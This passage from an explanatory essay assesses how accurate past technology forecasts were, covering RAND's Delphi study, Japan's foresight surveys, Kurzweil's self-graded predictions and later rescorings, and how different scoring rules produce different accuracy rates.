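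Convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, and some very odd answers survived the RAND exercise. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own retrospective, Bauman (2020) reports that one of the 82 experts predicted that armies would control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were surprised the other experts had not rejected the idea outright. Bauman credits the panels with correctly predicting artificial organs and automated translation. Their forecast of 8 billion people by 2100 was much too low, since the world passed that number in 2022.

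Bauman gives no hit rate, but Mullins does. Muehlhauser commissioned the work from the firm Bryce Space and Technology, whose analysts took 769 forecasts from 16 documents and established the outcome of 435. They used the 30% rule of Fye and colleagues, so an event that RAND's experts had expected in 2000 had to happen between about 1989 and 2011. Eleven of the 61 RAND forecasts they checked passed, or 18%. (Mullins prints 16.4%, which would be 10 of 61.) By the same rule, 12 of 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* passed, or 38%. These 32 were a different sample from Albright's hundred and included numerical forecasts, such as the size of the American population.

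The rule also penalises events that happen too early, which lowered RAND's score. Mullins used 58 expert forecasts for the statistical tests, nearly all of them from the RAND study. Nineteen of the events had happened, but only 10 within the allowed period, and the typical event came six years earlier than the experts had expected. Some events may seem early only because the forecasts were unclearly worded. For example, the RAND panels forecast a light rocket weapon for infantry by 1984, although American soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942. Bryce's analysts suspected that they were misunderstanding such items.

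It is unknown whether RAND's experts did better than uninformed guessers would have. Their forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, while Mullins calculated that an uninformed guess would succeed 21% of the time. She concluded that every method beat guessing, but the statistical test showed only that the experts' shortfall could be due to chance. Muehlhauser does not find the 21% figure convincing. One problem is that it assumes every event happens within 59 years. Most of the events that the experts forecast had not happened at all, so a real guesser would have done worse than 21%.

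### Japan's national surveys

Japan is a major exception to Muehlhauser's complaint that hardly anyone checks old forecasts. Its government has run a Delphi survey on science and technology about every five years since 1971, and since the early 1990s the organisers have had experts assess the past surveys. The first survey covered 644 topics and drew 2,482 responses. Most topics are short statements that something will be discovered, developed, put into use or widely adopted.

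Around 2009, twelve expert panels rated each topic in the first five surveys as fully realised, partially realised or not realised (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). They did not compare the predicted and actual years, because the actual year was often hard to determine. They rated about 70% of the topics as at least partially realised.

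That figure is far above RAND's 18%, but the difference lies largely in the rule. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) separates the two kinds of success, about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
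| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of full successes fell with every survey, but the experts did not necessarily get worse, because the questions changed. About a quarter of the topics in the first survey were short-term, compared with under 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also asked more often whether people would widely adopt a technology, which is hard to judge and which assessors tend to rate "partially realised". According to *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* by NISTEP, the government institute that now runs the surveys, assessors judged only 530 of the first survey's 644 topics. They included all topics due before 1991 and later ones that had already come true, but left out later ones that had not, which raised the first survey's success rate.

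"Partially realised" could also mean very little. In 1992 the experts forecast that by 2016 human effort would help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance. At the end of 2009, while the planet was warming, the assessors marked this as partially realised. They gave the same verdict to a forecast that scientists would clarify the neurobiological basis of human emotion.

Yokoo found that health, environment and safety did well when partial successes counted, and that computing and communications had a high share of full successes, as in Albright's test. Transport and energy did poorly. Every survey included some version of today's internet services, such as the 1971 forecast of a worldwide system for booking travel and hotels by 1980. Communications forecasts often failed because a better technology had arrived. The fifth survey included a forecast that an international network of digital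 telephone lines (ISDN) would cover almost every country by 2004, but by then the internet had made it unnecessary.

More topics became fully realised as the decades passed, but the unrealised share stayed at roughly 30%. The experts first expected a practical way of preventing the spread of cancer by 1993, and they postponed the date in each later survey. In the ninth survey, in 2010, they expected the technique in 2023 and general clinical use in 2032.

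Yokoo also notes that a median can hide the views of the few experts who see a breakthrough coming. In the sixth survey, just before the cloned sheep Dolly was announced in February 1997, the experts expected cloning of livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. The 1971 panel did better, forecasting a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000. Yokoo and Koshiba later tested the effect of the second round in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*. They found that repeating the questions narrowed opinion mostly on timing, and made the predicted date two or three years later on about a fifth of the topics. This does not show whether the later dates were usually more accurate.

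The most recent assessment, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics, mainly from the surveys of 1997 and 2001. Researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports. They sent doubtful cases to a network of experts and had specialists in each field confirm the verdicts. The share of topics realised fully or in part was again about 70%. The sample included 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier assessors had marked as unrealised, which should have lowered the rate a little.

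### When the forecasters grade themselves

Consulting futurists have less reason to look back at their forecasts. Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, explains that many of the forecasts belong to the client, and that clients act on a forecast, or fail to, soon after receiving it. He admits that futurists often try to change the subject when asked about accuracy. He graded 107 forecasts for 2025 that he, Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie had published in 1997 for 18 large organisations. They scored about 67%, but he graded them sixteen years before 2025, and a forecast could earn a good mark by being "on track".

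One such item was that energy use per person in the advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines rated it "on track" but noted that it would not happen if present trends continued. Use per person has fallen since 1990, but by much less than a third. An interim grade like this reflects the grader's expectations as much as the forecast.

The table sets out the rates together with the people who produced them.

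| Forecasts | Who judged | Number judged | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000*, list of 100 | Albright's eight outside experts | 100 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Same list | Hines, a futurist | 100 | Clearly occurred by 2000 | 49% |
| Same list | Rantanen | 100 | Happened by 2000 | About 20% |
| *The Year 2000*, other sample | Mullins and fellow analysts | 32 | Within 30% of the horizon | 38% |
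| RAND, 1964 | Mullins and fellow analysts | 61 | Within 30% of the horizon | 18% |
| Japan, 1971 | Expert groups | 530 | Fully realised, any date | 28% |
| Same survey | Same groups | 530 | At least partially realised | 64% |
| Japan, mainly 1997 and 2001 | Researchers, then experts | 1,596 | At least partially realised | About 70% |
| Coates, Mahaffie and Hines, 1997 | Hines, a co-author | 107 | Interim grade, 16 years early | About 67% |

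On the strict counts, the professionals were not clearly more accurate than the novelists. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were right on 171 of their 458 combined predictions, or 37%, if ambiguous cases count as wrong. Albright's figure of 45% for Kahn and Wiener is a little better, but they had filled their list with innovations they considered very likely, while many of the novelists' claims were speculative. The professionals' clearest advantage was in computing and communications, where Kahn and Wiener were right about four times in five.

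## How accurate were Ray Kurzweil and other bestselling futurists?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, built his reputation on computing, the subject the think tanks forecast best. He developed a scanner that could read any typeface and sold early speech recognition systems. His books, from *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1990 to *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. It holds that any information technology improves exponentially in power and price because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next.

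Most attempts to score Ray Kurzweil's predictions use *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the book's predictions as one of its five case studies. Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy range from 3% to 94%, depending on who did the scoring and how.

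### Kurzweil's score for himself

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied, reasonably, that it was unfair to single out seven when the book contained 108. According to his reply, which IEEE Spectrum printed, 89 of the 108 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", a total of 94%. By October he had found 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 115 of them correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up his well-known accuracy figure of 86%.

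"Essentially correct" meant that a prediction had not quite come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within a year or two. Kurzweil has since dropped that qualification at least once. AI for Good, a United Nations programme, quotes him as saying that 86% "were correct to the year", but his own count was 78%.

Kurzweil defends the generous category with a bet he made in 2002 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning it would converse well enough to be taken for a person. If this happened in 2033, he argues, he would lose the money but would still have been closer to the truth than critics who expected it to take centuries. That is a fair point about who understood the direction of change, but it fits badly with his own reason for making forecasts, which is that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong.

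The 12 late predictions matter less to his score than the way he reads the other 115. Some are plain hits. He predicted that people would mainly use portable computers, and in the third quarter of 2008 laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. Others depend on stretching ordinary words:

- "Most portable computers do not have keyboards." Kurzweil marked this correct by counting music players, cameras and handheld games as portable computers.
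- Computers are "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct too, and his evidence included a jacket with pockets for gadgets.
- Most users have servers at home for their documents, music and films. He accepted an ordinary computer with files on it.
- Three-dimensional chips are commonly used. He cited image sensors and a few other products, but a 2008 market survey in the IEEE Spectrum article expected such chips to reach only about 6% of the market outside memory by 2015.

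John Rennie, who wrote that article, objected that Kurzweil calls critics' literal readings of his predictions "myopic" but relies on his exact wording when that helps him. For instance, Kurzweil predicted eyeglass displays that project images onto the eye. He counted this as correct because a few such devices existed, and pointed out that he had never said they would be common.

Andy Hines, the futurist who regraded Kahn and Wiener's list, was more sympathetic. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, he called Kurzweil's ratings "essentially sound", apart from a few quibbles. Like Kurzweil, Hines graded his own forecasts without an outside judge, and his total was similar, at 88% including those that were "essentially correct".

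### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong recruited nine volunteers as outside judges of the 2009 predictions, mostly through the discussion forum LessWrong and a futurology forum. They rated 172 statements as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or chose "cannot decide". Each worked through the list in a different random order, and together they produced 531 ratings. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong reported that 42% of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false.

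A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, was less favourable, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Its members chose which predictions to rate and had no instructions to ignore errors in neighbouring sentences, so they may have marked down correct predictions that appeared next to wrong ones. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%, but still considered him an acceptable forecaster, "with very poor self-assessment".

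In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. In his call for help, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he again told them to ignore how difficult the predictions had been to make. He also asked them to judge the statements against 2019, not 2020, because the pandemic had just moved much of the world's teaching and many of its meetings online, a change Kurzweil had predicted for other reasons.

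This time 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false" (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). The share rated "true" or "weakly true" fell from 42% to 24% as the horizon increased from ten years to twenty.

All the raters agreed on only five statements, which they rated false. All five concerned virtual reality or lifelike remote presence, such as routine telephone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye. Kurzweil made many claims about this technology, so a single mistake about how fast it would spread made several of his predictions wrong. The two statements with the best average ratings were that the human underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would remain a political problem, with almost every move a person made stored in a database. Armstrong argued that the first was less obvious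 in 1999 than it looks now, because many people then expected utopian changes. The second was more impressive because it described a level of record-keeping that did not yet exist.

### What a share of votes measures

Karnofsky relied on Armstrong's two studies when he judged Kurzweil's record to be somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Dan Luu, a software engineer who published a review of famous futurists in 2022, thought Karnofsky had misread them. Karnofsky took the 12% to mean that 12% of the predictions were true, but Armstrong had calculated it by pooling all the votes on all the statements. Luu called it a "nonsensical number" that is almost useless for judging how many predictions came true. Luu preferred to average the ratings for each statement, with 1 for true and 5 for false, and round to the nearest verdict. By that method only 3 of the 105 statements count as true, because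 the best averages were 1.3, 1.4 and 1.45, and the next was 1.6.

Luu is right that a share of votes is not a share of predictions. His recount has a bias of its own, though, because an average can only reach "true" if the raters are nearly unanimous. Suppose that 34 people rate a statement, and 20 call it true, 8 weakly true and 6 false. The average is

(20 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 6 × 5) ÷ 34 = 1.94

which rounds to "weakly true", even though 59% of them called it true without reservation. The same thing happens at the other end of the scale. By Luu's method 32 of the 105 statements, or 30%, count as false, although 52% of the votes were "false". Averaging pushes disputed statements towards the middle, where the remaining 70 end up. Anyone who quotes the 3% as Kurzweil's strict score should also quote the 30%.

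The published figures imply that most raters considered between 3 and about 25 of the 105 statements fully true. Three statements had an average rating below 1.5, which is possible only if more than half the raters chose "true". If 12% of all votes were "true", at most 24% of the statements can have received a majority of such votes. This upper limit assumes that the statements received roughly equal numbers of votes, which they did, because 24 of the 34 volunteers rated all 105 and supplied 82% of the votes.

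Luu also objected that volunteers chose which statements to skip. This matters little for the 2019 study, because only four people skipped any and Armstrong found that removing them changed nothing to two significant figures. The objection is stronger for 2009, when one volunteer rated all 172 statements and another rated 68% of them, so two people cast more than half of the 531 votes. (Luu believed that Armstrong himself had rated all 172, but Armstrong thanks a volunteer named Olivia Schaefer for doing so.) Armstrong got nearly the same totals when he weighted all raters equally, which addresses the dominance of two people, but most statements still had only two or three raters.

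### Luu's own count

Luu also graded Kurzweil's predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited a Wikipedia list of them to support the 86% figure. Luu used the version of the list that Diamandis cited and found 4 hits among the 59 predictions he could rate, or 7%. When he included doubtful cases and decided them in Kurzweil's favour, he found 7 hits out of 62, or 11%.

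Luu graded the predictions strictly. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the book-sized computers, so he counted the prediction as a miss. Kurzweil also predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. By then, most speech recognition and machine translation used neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. But genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by a process resembling natural selection, were not widely used, so Luu marked the whole prediction wrong. The part about neural networks was a good prediction for 1999, when they were out of favour.

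Luu found the correct predictions boring. For example, he gave credit for the prediction that deaf people would widely use cochlear implants, but surgeons were already fitting these in 1999, and the number of implants grew steadily afterward.

The 7% and Kurzweil's 86% describe different predictions, so the first does not correct the second. Kurzweil graded 147 claims about 2009. The Wikipedia list paraphrases him and has only fifteen entries for 2009 and about forty for 2019, when his record was worse. It also leaves out some well-known predictions, including a correct one that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000, which happened in 1997, and a wrong one about life expectancy. Luu did show that the list Diamandis cited doesn't support the number he attached to it.

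When Kurzweil and Luu judged the same claim, they disagreed about how many people must use a technology for a prediction to count as true. Kurzweil counted his prediction about eyeglass displays as correct because some were on sale. Luu pointed out that pilots had worn head-mounted displays in 1999, so a few specialist users in 2009 did not show that Kurzweil had foreseen anything. Luu is more convincing on this claim, since by Kurzweil's standard it would already have been true when he wrote it.

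| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 82% entirely correct, 94% with "essentially correct" |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 78% correct, 86% with "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% of votes true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same statements, less one | 30% of votes true or weakly true |
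| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% of votes true or weakly true, 12% true |
| Luu's recount of those votes | 105 statements for 2019 | 3% with an average rating of "true" |
| Luu alone | 59 entries on Wikipedia's list, various dates | 7% right |

The volunteers' figures are the best guide to how often Kurzweil was at least roughly right, because neither group was grading its own predictions and Armstrong took the statements directly from Kurzweil's book. The figures suggest that he was at least roughly right on a third to two fifths of his ten-year predictions and about a quarter of his twenty-year ones. His success rate was lower on a strict reading, but how much lower depends on how the scorer divides his sentences into separate predictions.

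### How Kurzweil predicted life expectancy

In a 2001 essay on the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil extrapolated from past gains in life expectancy to make a prediction that is missing from Wikipedia's list. He described the lengthening of human life as another exponential trend. People had gained a few days of life expectancy every year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks every year in the nineteenth, and now they were gaining "almost a half a year every year". Within ten years, he wrote, they would gain more than a year every year. He later explained that he meant the years a person has left to live. Adding more than a year to that number every year would move the average person's death further away as time passes, so Kurzweil was predicting that life expectancy would have no limit by 2011.

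Luu checked the starting figure and found that American life expectancy was growing by about 0.2 years per year, and by only 0.1 among the groups that already lived longest. The worldwide figure was 0.3, but much of that came from poorer countries reducing early deaths, which they can do only once.

If life expectancy is already rising by 0.5 years annually, that gain has to grow 7% a year to reach one year by 2011. Starting from the true American figure of 0.2, it has to grow 17% a year. In fact the gain was not growing at all. From 1950, life expectancy rises in roughly a straight line that flattens slightly, so extrapolating the trend suggests only that people would live a little longer.

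Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that medical progress had so far been linear because it depended on accidental discoveries. He expected it to accelerate now that biologists could read and edit genes like software. This argument differs from the one in the 2001 essay. It may be right, but it predicts a break in the trend, and no one can tell from past gains in life expectancy when a break will come.

In the 1999 book he predicted that life expectancy would be "over one hundred" by 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this with the latest American figure of 78.9 years, and noted that the figure had dropped for three years in a row. Life expectancy in the United States was about 77 when the book came out, so it would have had to rise by more than a year every year, but it rose by only about two years in twenty. By 2016 Kurzweil was predicting unlimited life expectancy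 by 2029, 18 years later than the date he had given 15 years earlier.

### Luu's other futurists

Luu wanted to know whether today's long-range forecasts deserve belief, so he looked for people whose old forecasts he could check. Like Karnofsky, he avoided choosing them by their success. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and dropped six because they were too obscure or he found few gradable predictions from them. Most of Stephen Hawking's predictions, for example, were about a future too distant to check. Kurzweil and seven others remained on the list.

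| Futurist | What Luu used | How much of it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dixon | *Futurewise* (1998) | Introduction and first chapter in full, the rest skimmed | 8 of 79 (10%) |
| Michio Kaku | *Visions* (1997) | From the beginning to somewhere in the middle | 3% |
| Alvin Toffler | *Future Shock* (1970) | About nine chapters | Too vague to score |
| John Naisbitt | *Megatrends* (1982) | Part | Too vague to score |
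| Jacque Fresco | *Looking Forward* (1969) | Mainly the opening sections | Mostly not yet due, no hits found |
| Buckminster Fuller | One filmed interview | Its main predictions | Too few to score, no hits found |
| Gerard O'Neill | *2081* (1981) and *The Technology Edge* (1983) | The few claims already due | Mostly not yet due, no hits found |

Dixon, a British business speaker, made the largest number of checkable claims. He was right that mobile phones would be used wherever people then used landlines, and that digital cameras would replace 35mm film for ordinary users by 2010. A more typical prediction was that most households in wealthy nations would have several phone numbers by 2005. He correctly noticed that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that families would install many of them, but they bought mobile phones instead.

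Luu's grading of Dixon shows the limits of relying on one grader. Dixon expected "thousands" of amateurs to broadcast over the internet from their bedrooms to small audiences. Luu marked this wrong because Dixon had drastically underestimated how many would do it, which seems harsh, since the prediction's only fault was being too modest. Luu rejected Dixon's claim that all new homes in western countries would be "intelligent" by 2010, citing the recent buildings he had lived in. He was surely right, but another grader would have asked for better evidence. Marking the broadcasting prediction correct would raise Dixon's score only from 10% to 11%. Luu also published his reasons claim by claim, so that readers could challenge them, and corrected an error that one reader found.

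Kaku, a physicist who presents science on American radio and television, argued that his predictions would be better than other people's because he had interviewed more than 150 scientists. He predicted that a microprocessor would cost one cent in 2010 and a tenth of a cent in 2020, as cheap as scrap paper, so manufacturers could put one in everything. Chips did not become nearly that cheap. Kaku also predicted talking appliances and smart homes based on this price. Luu considered these predictions fairly good as a general direction, but marked them wrong because Kaku had implied that the devices would be everywhere.

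Kaku's 3% score is based on very few predictions. Luu said that it would be 6% if he gave full credit to one prediction that had received half, which implies that he scored about 17 predictions and awarded half a point in total. Luu left out everything that Kaku said "may" happen, since such statements can't fail. The half-point total also implies that he did not give full credit to Kaku's forecast that scientists would decode the complete human genome by 2005. The Human Genome Project announced that it had finished in 2003, although researchers didn't fill the last gaps until 2022. One more correct prediction would raise Kaku's score to about 9%.

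Toffler, a journalist who wrote with his wife Heidi, told readers of *Future Shock* to treat every "will" as if "probably" stood before it. In most of the book, he describes trends and invites readers to imagine them continuing. One of his few predictions with a date is that people would colonise the ocean "long before the arrival of A.D. 2000". Luu observed that Toffler tended to choose trends that were about to stop. Toffler listed record travel speeds, from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 in 1958 and 18,000 in orbit soon afterwards, but passengers today fly no faster than they did in 1970.

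Naisbitt's *Megatrends* drew on more than two million local newspaper articles over twelve years. He reasoned that newspapers have a fixed amount of space for news, so a subject that gains space must be replacing something people now care about less. Luu thought the book's general picture, such as the shift from an industrial to an information society, was better than any other futurist's on the list except perhaps Dixon's. He found only one concrete prediction, that a complete home computer system in 2000 would cost about as much as a telephone, radio, recorder and television did in 1982. Luu put that at $535 in 2000 dollars and marked the prediction wrong. "Near miss" would be fairer, since the cheapest new computers then cost about that much without a monitor or printer.

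The remaining three wrote mostly about times still in the future. Fresco, a designer, imagined a moneyless society run by computers. Luu quotes him as saying that Americans could have $100,000 a year for life within ten years, in return for working three hours a week for five years. As written, this isn't a failed prediction, because Fresco added that it "probably won't be done this rapidly". Fuller, the architect who popularised the geodesic dome, expected people to travel by radio, reasoning that atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. O'Neill, a physicist who campaigned for settlements in space, expected many space colonies by "2010 or thereabouts", with new ones added every year.

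Together, the three futurists whom Luu could score got about 12.5 of 155 predictions right, or 8%. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein reached 37% even with ambiguous cases counted as wrong, but different graders produced the two figures. Luu found many "unambiguously right" entries in Arb's data that he would have marked wrong or refused to grade, such as a passage by Asimov that is mostly questions about computers in professional sport. He nevertheless accepted that the three novelists scored significantly higher than the futurists on his list when near misses counted as failures.

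## Why do scorers of the same predictions disagree?

When Luu and Arb grade the same prediction differently, the reason is usually a scoring rule that one of them had adopted beforehand. They rarely disagree about what happened. The rules that matter most cover how to count near misses, whether to count vague claims, whether to give extra credit for difficult claims, and whether a prediction that came true late was wrong. Arb published its verdicts on Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, so anyone can change a rule and recalculate the scores.

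### Near misses

The table shows how the three hit rates change with the treatment of ambiguous cases and near misses.

| Ambiguous cases and near misses | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Counted as wrong | 23 of 66 (35%) | 129 of 325 (40%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |
| Counted as half right | 30 of 66 (45%) | 153 of 325 (47%) | 22.5 of 67 (34%) |
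| Counted as right | 37 of 66 (56%) | 177 of 325 (54%) | 26 of 67 (39%) |

Asimov's rate varies by 21 percentage points even though no verdict has changed, and he scores higher than Clarke only in the last row. Giving doubtful claims half credit moves every rate towards 50%. Asimov's and Clarke's rates were already close to 50%, so for them half credit gives nearly the same result as leaving those claims out.

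Luu leaves out ambiguous claims but counts near misses as wrong, because "a near miss is still a miss". Arb used the same mark for ambiguous claims and near misses, so nobody can calculate accuracy rates by Luu's method from Arb's totals. Asimov's rate by that method must be between 35% and 44%.

Someone deciding whether to invest money based on a claim should probably side with Luu. Half credit is more useful for judging whether a futurist had the right general idea. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, gives its score both ways. Of 69 forecasts, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a score of 48% for full hits alone and 57% with half credit for partial hits.

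### Vague and hedged claims

Luu's larger complaint is about passages that he does not regard as predictions, such as Asimov's questions about computers in professional sport. Asimov asked whether the public would lose interest if results became more predictable, or whether enough uncertainty would always remain to keep people watching, which covered both outcomes. Luu also would not score a passage saying that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", just as he left out Kaku's "may" statements. He also sets aside claims that an existing trend will grow somewhat, such as a warning that people would find pollution harder to bear.

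Arb's own raters had doubts about a remark in the 1986 book published under Clarke's name that people should start worrying about the values of military robots. They marked it right but wrote beside it, "almost too vague to mean anything".

Two strict scoring rules can together lower a futurist's accuracy rate considerably. For illustration, suppose a scorer objects to 5 of Asimov's 23 hits. Discarding those 5 lowers his rate from 23 of 52 (44%) to 18 of 47 (38%), while marking them wrong lowers it to 18 of 52 (35%). If the scorer also counts near misses as wrong, the rate falls to 18 of 66 (27%).

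Some hedged claims were also scored as misses. Clarke wrote that "we may one day have machines" that build solid objects as a loom weaves cloth, and Arb marked this right because of 3D printing. Clarke used similar wording in a claim about bulky air freight, which Arb marked wrong. The 1986 book called it "unlikely" that film-makers would ever use the giant-screen IMAX format, in its current form, for ordinary cinema releases. That counted as a miss, although "unlikely" leaves room for the opposite. Excluding every hedged claim would remove both hits and misses, so Clarke's accuracy rate could rise or fall.

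Luu also objects to how Karnofsky used the scores. Karnofsky argued that if casual predictions came true almost half the time, today's more careful forecasts about AI deserve attention. But a 45% rate on loosely worded claims is weak evidence of the rate to expect on precise ones, because a scorer can accept many different outcomes as fulfilling a loose claim.

### Difficulty

Giving difficult predictions more weight corrects for safe ones, but it barely changes the rates for Asimov and Clarke. If claims that Arb rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for difficulty count double, Asimov's rate goes from 44% to 45% and Clarke's stays within a point of 47%. Heinlein's falls from 32% to 26%, because he got only one of his difficult claims right.

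Some people defend futurists such as Kurzweil because their claims were bold. Luu responds with a hypothetical example. One person makes 40 boring predictions and gets 7 right (18%). Another makes the same 40 predictions plus 22 wild ones that all turn out wrong, which lowers the rate to 11%. Luu argues that the second person deserves no credit for boldness, because it produced no correct predictions. That reasoning seems right, and Heinlein's record resembles the second person's.

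Arb's difficulty ratings are also less precise than a five-point scale suggests. Its raters gave the claim that a man would begin "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002 the lowest difficulty, meaning "already generally known". They gave flying cars a 2, the grade for expert consensus. They seem to have treated silly claims as easy ones. This adds failed predictions to the lower grades, and may be one reason Clarke did better on difficult claims than on the rest.

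The combined score has a related weakness. It multiplies correctness by difficulty, so every wrong prediction earns 0, whether it was absurd or sensible.

### The argument over Heinlein

Readers of Karnofsky's post disputed individual verdicts as well as scoring rules. In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this wrong, taking Heinlein to mean travel for the general public. One reader objected that the first satellite went up only eight years later, and the first astronaut in 1961. The person who collected the data replied that the remark comes from a scene in which a couple argue about an aunt who has retired to the Moon. The reader looked up the passage and agreed that the context favoured mass travel, but said Heinlein could still have claimed that he literally meant any space travel.

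Arb and the reader did not settle a second disagreement, over Heinlein's prediction that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door "C.O.D." (cash on delivery). Arb took this to mean cheap travel for consumers. The reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready if governments paid for it, in which case Heinlein was arguably right.

In a third case, the reader thought Arb had been too generous in marking Heinlein correct for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The data collector agreed and changed the verdict to ambiguous, but the reader still considered the prediction a plain miss.

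Counting both space claims as right would have raised Heinlein's rate only from 32% to 35%, so the overall picture of him does not change. But the exchange shows that a verdict can depend heavily on a few lines around the prediction, which a spreadsheet usually omits.

Arb's defence is its openness. Its file gives the original wording, the difficulty and often a link to the evidence, so a critic can remove the easy claims or apply a harsher rule. It pays for corrections, promising this reader ten dollars, and logs them publicly. The data collector also conceded that most entries are far from modern forecasting questions, which can be read in only one way.

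Luu's objections show the limits of this defence. Readers can earn five dollars for reporting a wrong verdict but nothing for proposing a better scoring rule, and errors that nobody notices remain. For example, Arb's published file marks a 1986 forecast of large-scale fish farming to feed a growing population as wrong. By 2019 farms supplied about half of the fish that people ate, so a critic could reasonably call the forecast a hit.

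### Predictions that came true late

Scorers who wait longer tend to rate an old forecast higher, because a prediction first counted as a miss can come true late, while a hit almost never becomes a miss.

The same 1986 book reported that engineers were working on "computers that program computers", and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain as such machines came on the market. In 2022 Arb judged this as a prediction about 2019 and marked it wrong. That was fair, since programmers in 2019 still wrote nearly all their code themselves. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, built a program to grade old internet discussions. The work took about three hours, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the coding (Karpathy, 2025, *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*). The following June, the programmer Simon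 Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy as telling people that they could ask a newer model for whole single-use applications or ten times as many software tests. Willison also quoted the writer Paul Ford, who dated the change to November 2025, when the coding assistant Claude Code "suddenly got much better".

The first half of the forecast has come true. The second half is harder to judge because the book doesn't define retraining. If learning to direct a coding assistant counts, far more than thousands of programmers have done it. If retraining means having to find another trade, the evidence has to come from employment figures.

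Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that in the early 2000s people would speak to each other by telephone in different languages. Luu marked this wrong, and judged that machine translation of speech had been hopeless even in 2010. Skype began testing spoken translation in internet calls in 2014, Samsung built it into ordinary phone calls in 2024, and Apple and Google followed in 2025. Kurzweil had also predicted in 1999 that people would routinely use translating machines in conversation by 2019. Luu marked that one correct, though he thought the claim of "much higher quality" nearly meaningless. A scorer who counts the first prediction as late and the second as correct gives credit twice for one idea.

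In 1999 Kurzweil also wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have deep relationships with artificial personalities. Luu gave him no credit. However, the chatbot companion Replika had appeared in 2017, and by the mid-2020s millions of people talked to such companions, some of whom said they were in love. Because Kurzweil wrote "starting," a lenient scorer could count the prediction as correct and on time. Arb's verdict of wrong still stands for the "cybernetic companions" in the 1986 book, because those were to be descendants of factory robots, and today's companions are mostly software on a phone.

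A scorer can judge late predictions more consistently by applying Fye and colleagues' margin of 30% of the forecast horizon. The arrival dates in the table are approximate.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Accepted dates | Arrived | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers program computers | 1986 | 2019 | 2009–2028 | 2021–2025 | Hit |
| Telephones translate between callers | 1990 | About 2005 | 2000–2009 | 2014–2024 | Miss |
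| People start deep relationships with artificial personalities | 1999 | 2019 | 2013–2025 | 2017–2023 | Hit |

The arrival dates for automated programming range from the first assistants that wrote whole functions to Ford's account of late 2025. By this rule, at least the first half of the forecast that Arb marked wrong was correct.

When a prediction comes true late, that is good evidence that the futurist was right about what was possible and what people would want, but weaker evidence about the reasoning. Many engineers in 1986 hoped to automate programming by writing down experts' knowledge as explicit rules, whereas the models of 2025 learned from huge amounts of existing code. The book was right about the goal, but its prediction gave no hint of the method that worked. Kurzweil deserves somewhat more credit, because he expected cheaper computing to make machines good at speech, and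 the neural networks that eventually translated calls did depend on cheap computing.

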